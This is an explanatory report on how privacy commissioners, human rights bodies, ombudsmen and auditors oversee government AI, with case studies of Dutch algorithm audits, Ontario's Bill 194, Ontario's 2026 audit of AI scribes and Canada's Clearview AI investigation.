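# Independent oversight of government AI and the powers that make its warnings effective

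## Who the oversight bodies are and what powers they hold

Governments use software to award benefits, forecast crime, check passport photographs and match traffic fines to addresses. Some programs apply rules written by officials. Others use machine learning, which finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Automated decision-making covers both, including software that only shapes a decision a civil servant then signs. One reason to treat full and partial automation alike is that the official may lack the time or skill to do more than approve what the computer proposes (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe).

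Most democracies have oversight bodies, which are public offices that check whether government respects the law and people's rights and that take no orders from the ministries they review. Four types have jurisdiction over government AI: the privacy commissioner, the human rights commission, the ombudsman and the auditor general. All four existed before ministries began using machine learning, and they supervise it mainly with powers that legislatures wrote for other problems.

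### The four bodies and whom they answer to

A privacy commissioner applies the law on personal information. Europeans usually call this office a data protection authority, and its main law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds public authorities as well as companies. Under the regulation's *Section 2 Competence, tasks and powers*, the authority must send parliament and government an annual report, and anyone subject to its decisions can challenge them in court. In Germany, according to the OECD survey *Institutions Guaranteeing Access to Information*, the Bundestag debates the federal commissioner's reports and then gives its own opinion on the main issues.

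A human rights commission, called an equality body in the EU, applies human rights or discrimination law. It examines whether a rule or practice treats people worse because of their origin, sex, disability or another legally protected characteristic. Its ties to government are often closer than those of the other three. The Ontario Human Rights Commission describes itself as an arm's-length agency of government, and the Public Appointments Secretariat's *Ontario Human Rights Commission* page lists it under the ministry of the Attorney General. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024), which sets minimum standards for equality bodies, even lets such a body sit inside a ministry, provided nobody there can instruct it.

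An ombudsman investigates complaints about public administration, including cases where an office followed the law but still treated someone badly. More than 140 states have one, according to the *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), a standard from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's constitutional advisory body. The Commission prefers that parliament elect the ombudsman by a qualified majority, for a term longer than parliament's own.

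An auditor general examines how government spends money and runs its programmes, and reports to the legislature. Under INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), a statement of principles by the world association of national audit offices, auditors examine how a government carries out a policy but not the policy itself, unless a statute says otherwise. An auditor can therefore report that a fraud-detection program fails to find fraud, but will rarely say that the state should not profile claimants at all.

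Canadian provinces separate these offices quite clearly from the government. In New Brunswick, the auditor general and the ombud are responsible to the Legislative Assembly, and the assembly's officers serve fixed terms of seven to ten years, according to its *Legislative Officers* page. This prevents a minister who dislikes their findings from simply replacing them.

### Why one system can fall under all four

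A Dutch program for passport photographs shows how the remits overlap. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reported that the National Office for Identity Data could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged the quality of photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. It also found that the office had not assessed the consequences for data protection. This one audit therefore raised questions of public administration, equal treatment and privacy. If an applicant had complained about a wrongly rejected photograph and got no sensible answer, the ombudsman would have had a case too.

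The overlap is useful because each law has gaps. Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that most discrimination statutes protect only listed characteristics such as skin colour. A program can sort people into new groups that match none of them, and the result may be unfair but not legally discrimination. An ombudsman, who asks whether the state behaved properly, can still take up such a case, and so can a privacy commissioner if the program misuses personal data.

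Overlapping legal mandates do not guarantee that anyone checks government AI, however. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) found that the elected representatives, auditors and ombudsmen who check it have limited capacity and expertise. The 2024 EU directive partly addresses this for equality bodies by requiring states to give them the resources they need for their tasks, and its preamble mentions the staff and technology to assess automated systems. States had until June 2026 to write such standards into national law, according to a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing (2023, later updated).

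### Fixed rules and machine learning

Much of the software that these bodies examine is not what most people now mean by AI. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a program that only executes rules written by officials falls outside this definition or is a borderline case. The laws that the four bodies apply do not make this distinction. A benefits office that wrongly cuts off a claimant has done the same wrong whether a civil servant wrote the formula or a model learned it from data.

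When the Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) first surveyed the algorithms of central government, most were relatively simple and did jobs such as sending letters or making a first selection of benefit applications. None carried out policy without human involvement. The auditors built one framework for all of them, covering governance, data and model, privacy, IT controls and ethics. A year later they applied it to nine algorithms, including one that matched traffic fines with addresses and one that partly automated decisions on housing benefit.

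Another, simpler reason to study fixed-rule systems is that it takes years to judge whether a warning worked. One has to see what the government did about it and whether that held, and the cases that have run long enough mostly concern simple programs. Newer systems have less history. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, and the largest group, 167, was still experimental.

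The older cases are a good guide to what legal powers can do, but a weaker guide to how easily an overseer will find the fault. An auditor can read a fixed rule but usually has to test a machine-learning model, often on data that only the ministry holds.

### The powers, from weakest to strongest

The powers below are ranked by how tightly they bind the government. How often each one works in practice can be judged only from the cases.

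Every oversight body can make recommendations, which public bodies may lawfully decline. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit advised ministers to check their algorithms for bias. The state secretary for digitisation acted on the audit at once, while the police and the migration service gave responses that the auditors called "particularly worrying". Some ombudsmen make declining awkward. Ontario's ombudsman has a team that asks public bodies for written progress reports at set intervals and publishes the results, according to the OECD's *Public Integrity Handbook*. The Venice Commission wants every ombudsman to have an enforceable right to a reply from the ministry, which could still decline the recommendation.

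Reporting to the legislature is a stronger power. Without the government's consent, the oversight body can put its findings before people who can question ministers and change laws. The Bundestag, for example, debates its data protection commissioner's reports.

Compulsory access is the power to demand documents, data, systems or testimony. The Government of Ontario's *Auditor General Act* (1990) gives the province's auditor general this power through a duty to furnish information and a power to examine people on oath. Access changes nothing by itself, but the stronger powers are of little use without it. Dutch auditors could report that the police's Criminality Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when incidents will occur, had no check for bias, which nobody outside the police could easily have established without access. The AI Act, as amended in 2026, lets bodies that protect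 fundamental rights request technical files from the market surveillance authority, the national office that polices AI products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 77* page. If the documents do not settle whether someone broke the law, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system.

A notification duty requires a public body to come forward without being asked. Under the GDPR, for instance, a ministry must tell the data protection authority about breaches of personal data that put people at risk. Without such a duty, an overseer may not learn that a system exists, and so cannot demand its files. Only 5% of the 433 Dutch systems appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register.

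Prior consultation requires a public body to submit a planned system or rule for review before it takes effect. Under the GDPR, an agency must consult the data protection authority if it plans a high-risk use of personal data and cannot reduce the risk itself. The authority can then warn that the plan would probably break the law. This advice may be no more binding than other advice, but it comes before the plan affects anyone and possibly before the agency has signed a contract.

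A government must obey a binding order unless a court sets it aside or the law changes. The GDPR lets data protection authorities order changes by a deadline, order the erasure of data, or ban a use of data. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Powers of EDPS under Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2019) lists similar powers over the EU's own institutions, so the supervisor can order an EU agency to erase records. The powers of human rights commissions vary more. The UN General Assembly's *National institutions for the promotion and protection of human rights* (1993), better known as the Paris Principles, treats their opinions as advisory and allows binding decisions only within limits set by national law. The EU's 2024 directive likewise lets each state choose between non-binding opinions and binding decisions.

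Fines are mostly a penalty for disobeying orders. The European Data Protection Supervisor, for example, can fine an EU institution that disobeys one of its orders. Fines are an odd way to punish a government because they move public money from one public account to another. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether its data protection authorities can fine public bodies.

Standing, the right to bring a case in court, belongs at the top of the list of powers, above the binding order. A body with standing still has to ask a judge, but in some countries a court can strike down the statute behind a system, which no commissioner can do. The Venice Commission would prefer ombudsmen to have the power to challenge statutes in this way. Equality bodies in the EU must have at least one of three rights: to sue on behalf of victims, to support a victim's own case, or to sue in their own name. In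 case C-54/07, which an equality body brought in its own name, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a court can find discrimination even when nobody has identified a victim. A body that can only support a victim's case has to wait for a victim who knows about the software and is willing to sue.

### Advising on a bill and supervising a system

Many of these bodies have both enforcement and advisory roles, which are easy to confuse. The GDPR requires the same authority to enforce the regulation and to advise parliament and government on new laws. An authority can therefore ban a ministry's system but can only give an opinion on a bill that would make the system lawful. When EU data protection bodies gave an opinion on amendments to the AI Act, they supported closer cooperation between rights bodies and market surveillance authorities and suggested clearer roles for each, as the legal news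 site Mondaq reported. Legislators did not have to follow this advice.

So when people complain that a government "ignored its privacy commissioner", they may mean that it rejected advice on a bill, which is a political choice the law permits, or that it disregarded an order about a system in use, which is unlawful.

### Two ways of being overruled

The most common way for an oversight body to fail is for a ministry to decline its advice. The law then stays unchanged, but a court, a parliamentary inquiry or a later minister may still take up the warning. In the Netherlands, the Council of State, the association of municipalities and the National Ombudsman all pointed to problems in the law on income-related benefits. Agreement like this between oversight bodies, whether they act jointly or separately, is called convergence. A parliamentary committee later found that the government had failed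 to take the problems seriously, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

The other way is for the legislature to change the law. This is the only way for politicians to defeat a binding order that the courts have upheld, and it can remove the legal basis on which the oversight body acted. Legislatures can also narrow an overseer's jurisdiction before it issues any order. When Ontario's government was selling part of the electricity company Hydro One, Marin, Miller and colleagues, eight independent officers including the ombudsman, the privacy commissioner and the auditor general, objected jointly that they would no longer be able to give the public information about its operations. The province's *Auditor General Act* now has a section headed "Restrictions re: Hydro One Inc."

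The legislature can also postpone the date when duties apply. The AI Act's duties for its listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postponed them to 2 December 2027 on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Future of Life Institute's page *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date.

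Neither way of overruling is improper in itself, and there is a serious democratic argument that elected legislators should have the last word over appointed commissioners. But a refusal leaves the old law in place to be enforced, while an amendment may not.

### Four questions for every case

Whether an oversight body's warning had any effect comes down to four questions.

1. Did the law or policy change as advised? A government can adopt the convenient half of a recommendation, and it can change course because of an election or a newspaper story, so the answer depends on comparing what the body asked for with what the government then did, and why.
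2. Was the system changed or stopped? A ministry can switch off a program and keep the law that allowed it, or amend the law and keep the program running. Stopping also has costs. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank withdrew an algorithm for assessing personal budget applications, its staff had more to do by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.
3. How long after the first warning did the change come, and how many people did the system affect meanwhile? The clock starts when an oversight body first raised the problem. A remedy that comes after ten years may be complete on paper and of little use to those who lost their income in the second.
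4. Did the result last? Courts can annul orders, legislatures can reverse them, and a ministry can buy a new system with the old fault.

A prompt response is weak evidence on the last question. The Dutch state secretary acted at once on the 2022 audit. Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined a different and larger set of systems and reported that government organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of them. It also reported that the organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

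## Ontario: advice rejected in the 2024 law on public-sector AI

In May 2024 the government of Ontario introduced Bill 194, which covered cyber security, AI and children's data in the public sector. Before it became law, the province's privacy commissioner, human rights commission and law reform agency all objected that the bill left cabinet and ministers to write nearly every rule on AI later. A legislative committee then voted down every opposition amendment that reached a vote. The government was free to reject the objections because they were advice, so the case is a fairly good test of what advice can achieve when a majority government does not want it.

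### A law made mostly of powers to regulate

Schedule 1 of the bill created a new statute, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024, which came into force in January 2025. Its AI provisions fill a page and a half, according to the Law Commission of Ontario's *Bill 194 Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector* (2024). Cabinet can require public bodies to tell people about their use of AI, set up accountability frameworks and manage risks, and it can prohibit some uses. The minister can set technical standards. The duties on public bodies begin only when a regulation spells them out and names the bodies that must comply, so the Act by itself requires ministries and school boards to do very little about AI.

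The legislators also defined AI by whether a system "infers from the input it receives", as quoted in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Software that follows fixed rules may therefore fall outside even the future regulations, as it may under the EU's AI Act.

Todd McCarthy, the minister responsible, defended this design before the Standing Committee on Justice Policy on 14 November 2024. The transcript, *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024), records his promise that proposed regulations would appear on a public registry and that the privacy commissioner's office would be closely involved. Chris Glover, a New Democrat, objected that the word "regulation" occurred 52 times in the bill and "transparency" once. His underlying complaint was a real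 one, since cabinet makes regulations without a debate in the legislature, though the word count itself proves little. McCarthy replied that the power to regulate would keep the government "nimble and agile" as the technology changed.

Patricia Kosseim, the Information and Privacy Commissioner, testified later that morning. She accepted the use of regulations and the need for technical standards to evolve, but she wanted the statute itself to include the core principles, which she thought nobody would dispute, and bans on uses already known to be harmful. Her examples included social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and predicting crime from personality traits alone. Cabinet could add further bans later.

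A statute that requires AI to be valid and reliable does not need amending each time a new model appears, which answers most of the minister's argument. But broad principles are easy to satisfy on paper, which may be why much of the commissioner's written advice dealt with who would check compliance.

### What the three bodies asked for

Kosseim's office had submitted its advice in June 2024, five months before the hearings. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024) begins with six recommendations on the general design of Schedule 1.

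1. Add a purpose clause with five principles. Public bodies should collect only the personal information they need, and should be open about how they meet their duties. AI systems should be valid, reliable and safe, and should protect privacy and human rights. Standards for children's technology should respect children's rights, and someone independent of government should review compliance. The bill had a preamble on privacy and transparency, but a preamble alone lacks the force of law, and courts do not read preambles consistently.
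2. Confirm that the commissioner keeps all her existing powers over public bodies when they act under the new Act.
3. Require public consultation before cabinet or the minister makes regulations, on the model of Ontario's health privacy law.
4. Require the minister to consult the commissioner before making regulations or directives that affect privacy or access to information. The bill already let other statutes prevail in a conflict, but she wanted to stop conflicting rules from arising at all.
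5. Publish the minister's directives, which the bill exempted from the usual publication rules.
6. Protect whistleblowers who report breaches of the Act, with a fine of up to $5,000 for anyone who retaliates against them.

Recommendation 2 mattered most for enforcement, because Schedule 1 let only the government check whether public bodies obeyed the new rules and set no penalty for disobeying them. In her speaking notes, *Standing Committee on Justice Policy of the Legislative Assembly Re Bill 194*, Kosseim put independent oversight first and urged members to concentrate on a short list of changes. That list included only two of the six recommendations above, the purpose clause and the oversight clause. She also pointed out that Quebec's privacy law, a federal bill and an Alberta bill all gave a privacy commissioner a role in automated decision-making.

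The Ontario Human Rights Commission's submission to the minister, *Bill 194, Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector*, relies largely on examples of harm in other countries. In Denmark, a system for detecting welfare fraud led to about 50,000 investigations, 8% of which ended in any punishment. The submission also cites an Ontario case, in which reviewers of the Peel District School Board found that software for screening prospective teachers picked people who resembled earlier hires, which may have shut out qualified racialised applicants.

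The commission wanted human rights named in the preamble and principles written into the Act. It also asked for a duty to explain individual decisions, which the commissioner's six recommendations lack. It wanted people to be able to learn how an AI system had used their data, and agencies to keep that data long enough for them to bring a discrimination claim, for which Ontario allows one year. The commission thought the government's priorities should include policing and social assistance, alongside the schools, hospitals and children's aid societies that the bill singled out.

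The Law Commission, an independent agency that advises on law reform, proposed the most extensive changes. It suggested specific wording to bring police, courts and tribunals under the Act, since facial recognition and predictive policing could otherwise spread without safeguards. It also wanted a public registry of all government AI, compulsory impact assessments, independent audits of risky systems, and a review of the law within two years.

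| Question | Privacy commissioner | Human Rights Commission | Law Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for AI | In the Act, as a purpose clause | In the Act, as a declaration of principles | In the Act, with a stronger preamble |
| Forbidden uses | Bans in the statute, with more possible by regulation | Full bans where the protection of rights requires them | Public consultation on which uses to ban |
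| Openness | Publication of the minister's directives | Disclosure of AI use and, where possible, of test results | A public registry, and notice to people whom AI decisions affect |
| Influence on regulations | A duty to consult the public and the commissioner | Engagement with the groups most at risk | Public input on the most urgent regulations |
| Who enforces | The commissioner, with her existing powers | The government, with clearer powers | A new AI commissioner whom the Assembly appoints |

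The three agreed on almost everything except the last row. The human rights commission asked the government to clarify its own powers when a public body keeps using an unlawful system, such as the power to order a pause, but did not ask for an independent enforcer. The Law Commission wanted a separate AI commissioner, chosen unanimously by a panel with one member from each recognised party.

These three warnings carry a little less weight than three independent ones would. The privacy and human rights commissions had issued a joint statement on AI in May 2023, and in its letter the human rights commission referred the minister to Kosseim's submission for a fuller account of the principles. The Law Commission was developing an impact assessment with the human rights commission. But the agreement extended well beyond these offices. Glover asked witness after witness whether the principles belonged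 in the bill, and he listed the Council of Canadian Innovators and the Vector Institute, an AI research body, among those who said yes. Brian Saunderson, a government member, disputed his account of one witness, saying that Charles Finlay of the Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst had opposed writing human rights into the statute.

### The oversight clause in committee

The committee went through the bill clause by clause on 21 November. A second transcript, which the Legislative Assembly of Ontario published under the same title, covers what happened to the commissioner's recommendation 2. Glover moved it as the first amendment of the day, in almost the same words the commissioner had used. Under it, the commissioner "shall have all the powers, duties and functions currently established by" Ontario's main privacy statutes, and by any other law that gives her a role, over the public bodies subject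 to the new Act. Glover's version opened with "For greater certainty", a phrase drafters use when a clause confirms the law without changing it.

Brian Riddell, speaking for the government side, said that they wanted to leave the bill as it was and were ready to vote. Government members gave their reasons only as the opposition kept talking. Saunderson objected that the commissioner deals with information and access requests, while human rights are a separate matter. That was a fair reply to Glover, whose speech had drifted into human rights, but it did not address the clause, which concerned the commissioner's privacy powers. Riddell said that Schedule 1 already gave the commissioner oversight and that any more would "impede the flexibility of the government to operate properly". The commissioner read Schedule 1 as giving her none. If she did already have these powers, it is hard to see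 how a clause confirming them could have reduced the government's flexibility.

Will Bouma objected on democratic grounds. He suggested that the commissioner resign, "win an election and then become the minister", so that an elected official, rather than an unaccountable bureaucrat, would oversee the new law. His taunt contained a serious argument. Rules on AI determine how public bodies spend money and treat people, and voters can remove the politicians who make those rules but cannot remove a commissioner. McCarthy had made the same case more politely a week earlier, telling the committee that he would answer to the legislature for the Act under the principle of responsible government.

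Kristyn Wong-Tam, another New Democrat, replied that the privacy commissioner is an officer of the legislature, like the Integrity Commissioner and the Auditor General. The legislature has such officers because they are independent of the government of the day. Bouma then narrowed his point, saying he accepted officers who investigate and report, but that "powers, duties and functions" should stay with elected members. He added that the Integrity Commissioner can only report. Glover answered that the legislature had given the privacy commissioner these powers, and that the commissioner was asking to keep using them.

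Glover had the stronger argument. Bouma's comparison fits an officer who only reports, but the privacy commissioner already issues orders, as Kosseim had reminded the same committee when she described her powers over children's data. The clause also would not have let her write rules on AI. The objection would be stronger against a commissioner who made AI policy, but none of the three bodies had proposed that.

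The Law Commission had warned that the bill would take the important decisions away from legislative and public review by leaving them to regulations. Elected ministers would still make those decisions, but the other elected members would not debate them first. However, a committee of elected members rejected the amendment, and they were entitled to do so even if their reasons were poor.

The committee rejected the clause without a recorded vote because Glover asked for one just after the chair had put the question. The clerk recorded the later votes on amendments, most of which went six to one.

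### The rest of the advice

The commissioner's other recommendations failed the same day, at first sometimes with a reason and later mostly without one. Riddell opposed a duty to consult her before issuing cyber security directives because the government already consulted her regularly and because the duty could cause delay during an attack. The worry about delay is sensible for emergencies but less convincing for directives about children's technology in schools, where he gave much the same answer.

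He opposed publishing directives because hackers might learn from them. An exception for sensitive details might have addressed this concern, and Glover asked whether he could reword his amendment on the spot. He could not, because the House had limited the time for the bill and the deadline for new amendments had passed.

Riddell said that existing law already protected public servants who blew the whistle. He also said that banning certain uses of AI in the statute could limit innovation, and that ethical guidelines already dealt with many of the concerns. The Auditor General later tested how well some of those guidelines worked.

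In the morning, government members told the opposition to save the subject of human rights for the amendment to the preamble, which came last. The chair then ruled that amendment out of order. A committee can change a preamble at that stage only if other amendments make the change necessary, and it had passed no such amendments.

Saunderson answered that a discriminatory AI system would already be illegal, because Ontario's Human Rights Code prevails over other provincial laws unless a statute expressly says otherwise. The human rights commission agreed with him about the Code. But the Code lets people challenge discrimination after it happens, and the commission also wanted public bodies to have a duty to assess the effects on rights as part of managing risk. Glover replied that the legislature had overridden the Code before, in a 2022 law on education workers.

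By the end of the day the committee had voted down 27 opposition amendments. It passed two, both from the government. One corrected the minister's title, and the other exempted the Legislative Assembly from the Act's rules for public bodies.

### What the commissioner did gain

Schedule 2 of the bill gave the commissioner new powers by amending the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act, the access and privacy law for provincial institutions. Institutions must now prepare privacy impact assessments and, as under the GDPR in Europe, report breaches of personal information to her when there is a real risk of significant harm. The commissioner can review how an institution handles personal information, and whistleblowers can bring her evidence that an institution has broken the act. McCarthy presented these changes as the first real update in some 30 years.

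The new powers have gaps that matter for AI. Only people whom an institution has notified of a breach gained the right to complain to Kosseim. She had warned the committee that people who believed a ministry collected too much data about them, or held incorrect data, would have no such right, and that Ontarians would end up with fewer privacy rights than other Canadians. An amendment to widen the right failed, and government members offered no argument against it. Schedule 2 also does not cover school boards or children's aid societies, although McCarthy had named both, along with hospitals, as the bill's first focus.

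The commissioner learns from breach reports when data has leaked, but nothing in the AI part of the Act requires anyone to tell her when a ministry buys a program that ranks benefit claimants.

Losing the oversight clause probably took no powers away from Ontario's privacy commissioner, because it would only have confirmed ones she already had. Where the new Act conflicts with a privacy statute, the privacy statute prevails, so she can still act if a ministry's AI system misuses personal information. She has no authority over the rest of the new regime, such as whether a public body has managed the risk of bias or has a working accountability framework. The government is responsible for enforcing those duties, once they exist.

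In May 2026, the Auditor General described the Act as a set of powers to regulate, with bans on misuse left to "future regulations", and named no AI regulation made under it. This was three years after the two commissions' joint statement and 16 months after the Act took effect.

The two commissions continued to offer advice, issuing joint principles on AI in January 2026. Their 2023 statement had already set out six principles, which the human rights commission's letter on the bill explains: AI should be valid and reliable, safe, privacy protective, transparent, accountable and human rights affirming. Both sets of principles were only recommendations.

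The government's own AI Directive, an internal policy that binds ministries and provincial agencies, does require that their use of AI be "human rights–affirming and non-discriminatory". Both commissions had been advising the ministry on its AI framework since 2023, so they likely influenced this wording. The government was willing to adopt the principles as a policy that it could change and enforce by itself, but not to put them into a statute.

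### The Auditor General's audit

Shelley Spence, the Auditor General, published her audit of the government's use of AI in May 2026, after her office had worked on it from January to November 2025. The auditors interviewed officials and members of the committee that endorses AI projects, and checked whether selected projects from five budget years complied with the AI Directive. They also read security assessments, usage statistics, and the bids and scores from a large purchase of medical software. At the end, the ministry's managers confirmed in writing that they had provided all the information they knew of that could affect the findings.

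The ministry was the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, which sponsored Bill 194 and leads on AI for the whole civil service.

#### Websites, training and a face-matching system

Between April and August 2025, about 12,000 civil servants visited roughly 400 AI websites from government devices. Microsoft's security software rated 244 of these sites, about 60%, at five out of ten or lower, which the auditors treated as unsafe. The ministry had not blocked many of them and had no controls to stop staff from uploading health card numbers or contracts. The audit does not show that anyone leaked personal data, but the ministry could not have known if they had, because it could see only which sites people visited and not what they did there.

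Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI site that the government had approved, accounted for 6% of staff use of such sites. The ministry had offered a course on responsible AI since January 2024. The auditors thought it thorough, but it was voluntary, and by August 2025, 3% of staff (1,800 of 55,000) had completed it.

The finding closest to what the commissioners had feared concerned the Document Verification Service, which will use facial recognition to check the identity of people who sign up for online government services, and later perhaps for social assistance. The AI Directive requires testing on representative data. One of the vendor's reports covered 214 people, a group it described as too small. Another tested the system's defence against spoofing on only two age bands. The ministry did not challenge either report and had no plan for better tests, so some groups could be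 rejected more often than others without anyone noticing. The finding gives little support to Riddell's claim that existing guidelines were enough.

#### The AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors, and since April 2025 health providers have been able to buy from this list. They may also buy from other vendors.

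Bidders first had to declare that they met a set of requirements. Those who did went on to a scored stage, with 530 points available:

| Criterion | Points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% |
| Accuracy of the medical notes | 20 | 4% |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% |

The pass mark was 371, with no minimum for any single criterion, so a bidder who scored zero on accuracy, bias and every security item could still have reached 407.

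Supply Ontario tested accuracy by giving every vendor recordings of the same two simulated consultations and having medical professionals judge the notes the systems produced. Nine of the 20 approved systems invented content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. The vendors ran the recordings through their systems on their own premises and sent in the results, so the evaluators never watched a system work and had only the vendors' signed assurance that nobody had edited the notes.

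The test was small, with only two simulated recordings, and it does not measure how many errors reach real patient files. Official guidance tells doctors to check the drafts, but the software was not required to make them confirm that they had. The auditors did not report any harm to patients. Still, these systems passed, and Supply Ontario had the evaluators' comments on the errors in its own records when it approved them.

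Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted no independent security report or certification, and five submitted no threat or privacy assessment. Supply Ontario accepted these vendors' declarations that the documents existed.

#### What the government accepted

Spence made ten recommendations. The ministry agreed to all five of its recommendations, and Supply Ontario agreed to four of its five and half of the other. Supply Ontario accepted minimum scores for future AI purchases but refused to give more weight to security, bias and accuracy, because it considered the first-stage declarations and second-stage scores adequate together. Nobody had checked the declarations, so this was not a reasonable defence.

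On paper, this is a far better result than the commissioners had in 2024, but agreement does not guarantee action, and some of the agreements are vague. Spence recommended that Supply Ontario make live demonstrations mandatory, and it agreed but said only that it would "consider" them. It also agreed to look into the feasibility of making doctors confirm that they had reviewed a note.

Among the more concrete steps, the ministry reported that it had blocked high-risk websites since the audit and that about 23,000 civil servants a month now used Copilot Chat. Supply Ontario said its current scribe contracts require an annual security report. The auditors had not verified the ministry's account of its progress and will return to it in a follow-up after two years.

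Spence found that Ontario's AI strategy, unlike the EU's AI Act, named no practices that the government should never adopt, even though the 2024 Act allows cabinet to prohibit some. She recommended that the ministry study other governments' strategies and add the missing elements, renewing a request the commissioner had made 18 months earlier, in 2024. The ministry agreed and promised standards, governance structures and clear priorities, but it did not mention bans or commit to anything specific.

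#### What the auditor could do that the others could not

The main difference was access to evidence. When the commissioners and the Law Commission advised on the bill, they had to argue from scandals in Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States, and a government can reply that its own systems will be better. Spence had Ontario's network statistics and scoring sheets. Her office has a legal right to such material and can ask for it without a complaint or a data breach. The commissioner can also investigate, but only matters involving personal information. The missing privacy assessments might have fallen within her remit, but the 4% weight for accuracy was a purchasing decision outside it.

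Spence also addressed her report to the Speaker of the legislature, and the ministry and Supply Ontario had to answer it point by point in the same document. The government did not have to answer the submissions on Bill 194 in this way. Riddell answered some of the commissioner's recommendations in a sentence or two, and the only response to others was "ready to vote".

The auditor's powers are also limited. She could not order Supply Ontario to take a vendor off the list, and she did not recommend it. Most of her advice on scribes applies to future purchases. Her report came out a year after the list opened, and providers had been free to buy the systems throughout that year. Because an auditor judges how well the government carries out its policy, the AI Directive was a natural standard for the audit. The audit did not consider whether Ontario should have an independent AI regulator, which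 the commissioner had asked for and the committee had rejected.

### Bill 97

Bill 97, of April 2026, retroactively removed ministers' records from Ontario's freedom-of-information law during litigation over the premier's phone logs. The bill had nothing to do with AI, but it changed the law that the privacy commissioner enforces and that Schedule 2 of Bill 194 had strengthened less than two years before.

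In 2024 the government had rejected her advice but left her existing powers intact, so she could still use them and repeat her recommendations. Bill 97, however, changed the law during a dispute under it, much as EU legislators did after an order against the police agency Europol. An officer of the legislature can respond to that only by persuading a later legislature to change the law back.

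## Canada: one finding on Clearview AI under different legal powers

Ontario's commissioners could only advise on Bill 194, so their defeat does not show whether a binding order would have worked better. The case of Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition, is a closer test. Four Canadian privacy commissioners investigated the company together and published a single finding in 2021. Three of them could order Clearview to change its practices, while the federal commissioner could only recommend changes.

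### What the commissioners found

Clearview's software copies photographs of faces from public websites such as Facebook and YouTube, measures each face and turns the measurements into a numerical identifier. When a police officer uploads a picture of a stranger, the software looks for matching identifiers and returns the photographs, with links to the pages they came from. Clearview does not ask the people photographed for consent. Its collection grew from about three billion images to 30 billion by 2023, according to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026).

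In early 2020, after press reports that Clearview was marketing its service in Canada, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta began the inquiry reported in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). Clearview's main defence was that anyone can see the photographs it collected. British Columbia, for example, lets companies use some "publicly available" information without consent, and its rules mention magazines, books and newspapers. The commissioners thought social media was different, because people keep some control over what they post there. Clearview's reading would exempt almost everything on the open internet from the consent requirement.

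They also judged the company's purpose unreasonable. People had posted their pictures for social reasons, and Clearview used them to sell searches to the police. The data was extremely sensitive, since a face identifies someone for life and the database included children.

The commissioners recommended that Clearview stop offering the service in Canada, stop collecting facial images of people in Canada, and delete those it already had. Clearview answered that it no longer served Canadian clients, having left the market in July 2020 during the investigation. It called the other two recommendations unjustified and impossible to carry out.

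### A nearly controlled comparison

The four offices examined the same company over the same months, relied on the same evidence and issued the same report. They differed mainly in their powers. In a letter that the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia quoted in its later order, Clearview was told that if it refused the offices' advice, the three provincial bodies would seek binding orders and the federal office could take the matter to the Federal Court, generally within a year. The federal office still has to go to court when a company refuses its advice, as it did over Google search results in 2026, according to Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over 'right to be forgotten' case*.

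The comparison has one large flaw as a guide to government AI, because the orders bound a company and not a police force. Unlike a government, Clearview cannot amend the law it broke, so the orders may look more durable here than they would against a ministry. But Clearview is also a foreign company that had already left Canada, which makes it harder to coerce than a Canadian police force.

The timing also makes it hard to compare the effects of the different powers. Clearview left Canada before any commissioner had ordered anything, so the most visible result was the same in all four jurisdictions. Because the offices acted together, Clearview knew when it rejected the federal recommendations that three provincial orders were likely, and nobody can tell how it would have treated the federal office alone.

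### The orders in court

In December 2021 British Columbia's commissioner prohibited Clearview from offering its service in the province. He also ordered it to make best efforts to stop collecting the faces of people there without consent, and to delete those it had. In a lawsuit in Illinois, Clearview had agreed to take steps to stop acquiring the faces of that state's residents and to block searches of them. It told the commissioner it could not do anything similar for British Columbia, but did not say why.

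The Alberta and Quebec commissioners made similar orders, and Clearview challenged all three. In British Columbia it argued that the province had no authority over an American company that no longer did business there. The province's Supreme Court, its trial court, rejected this argument in December 2024, and the Court of Appeal did the same in February 2026.

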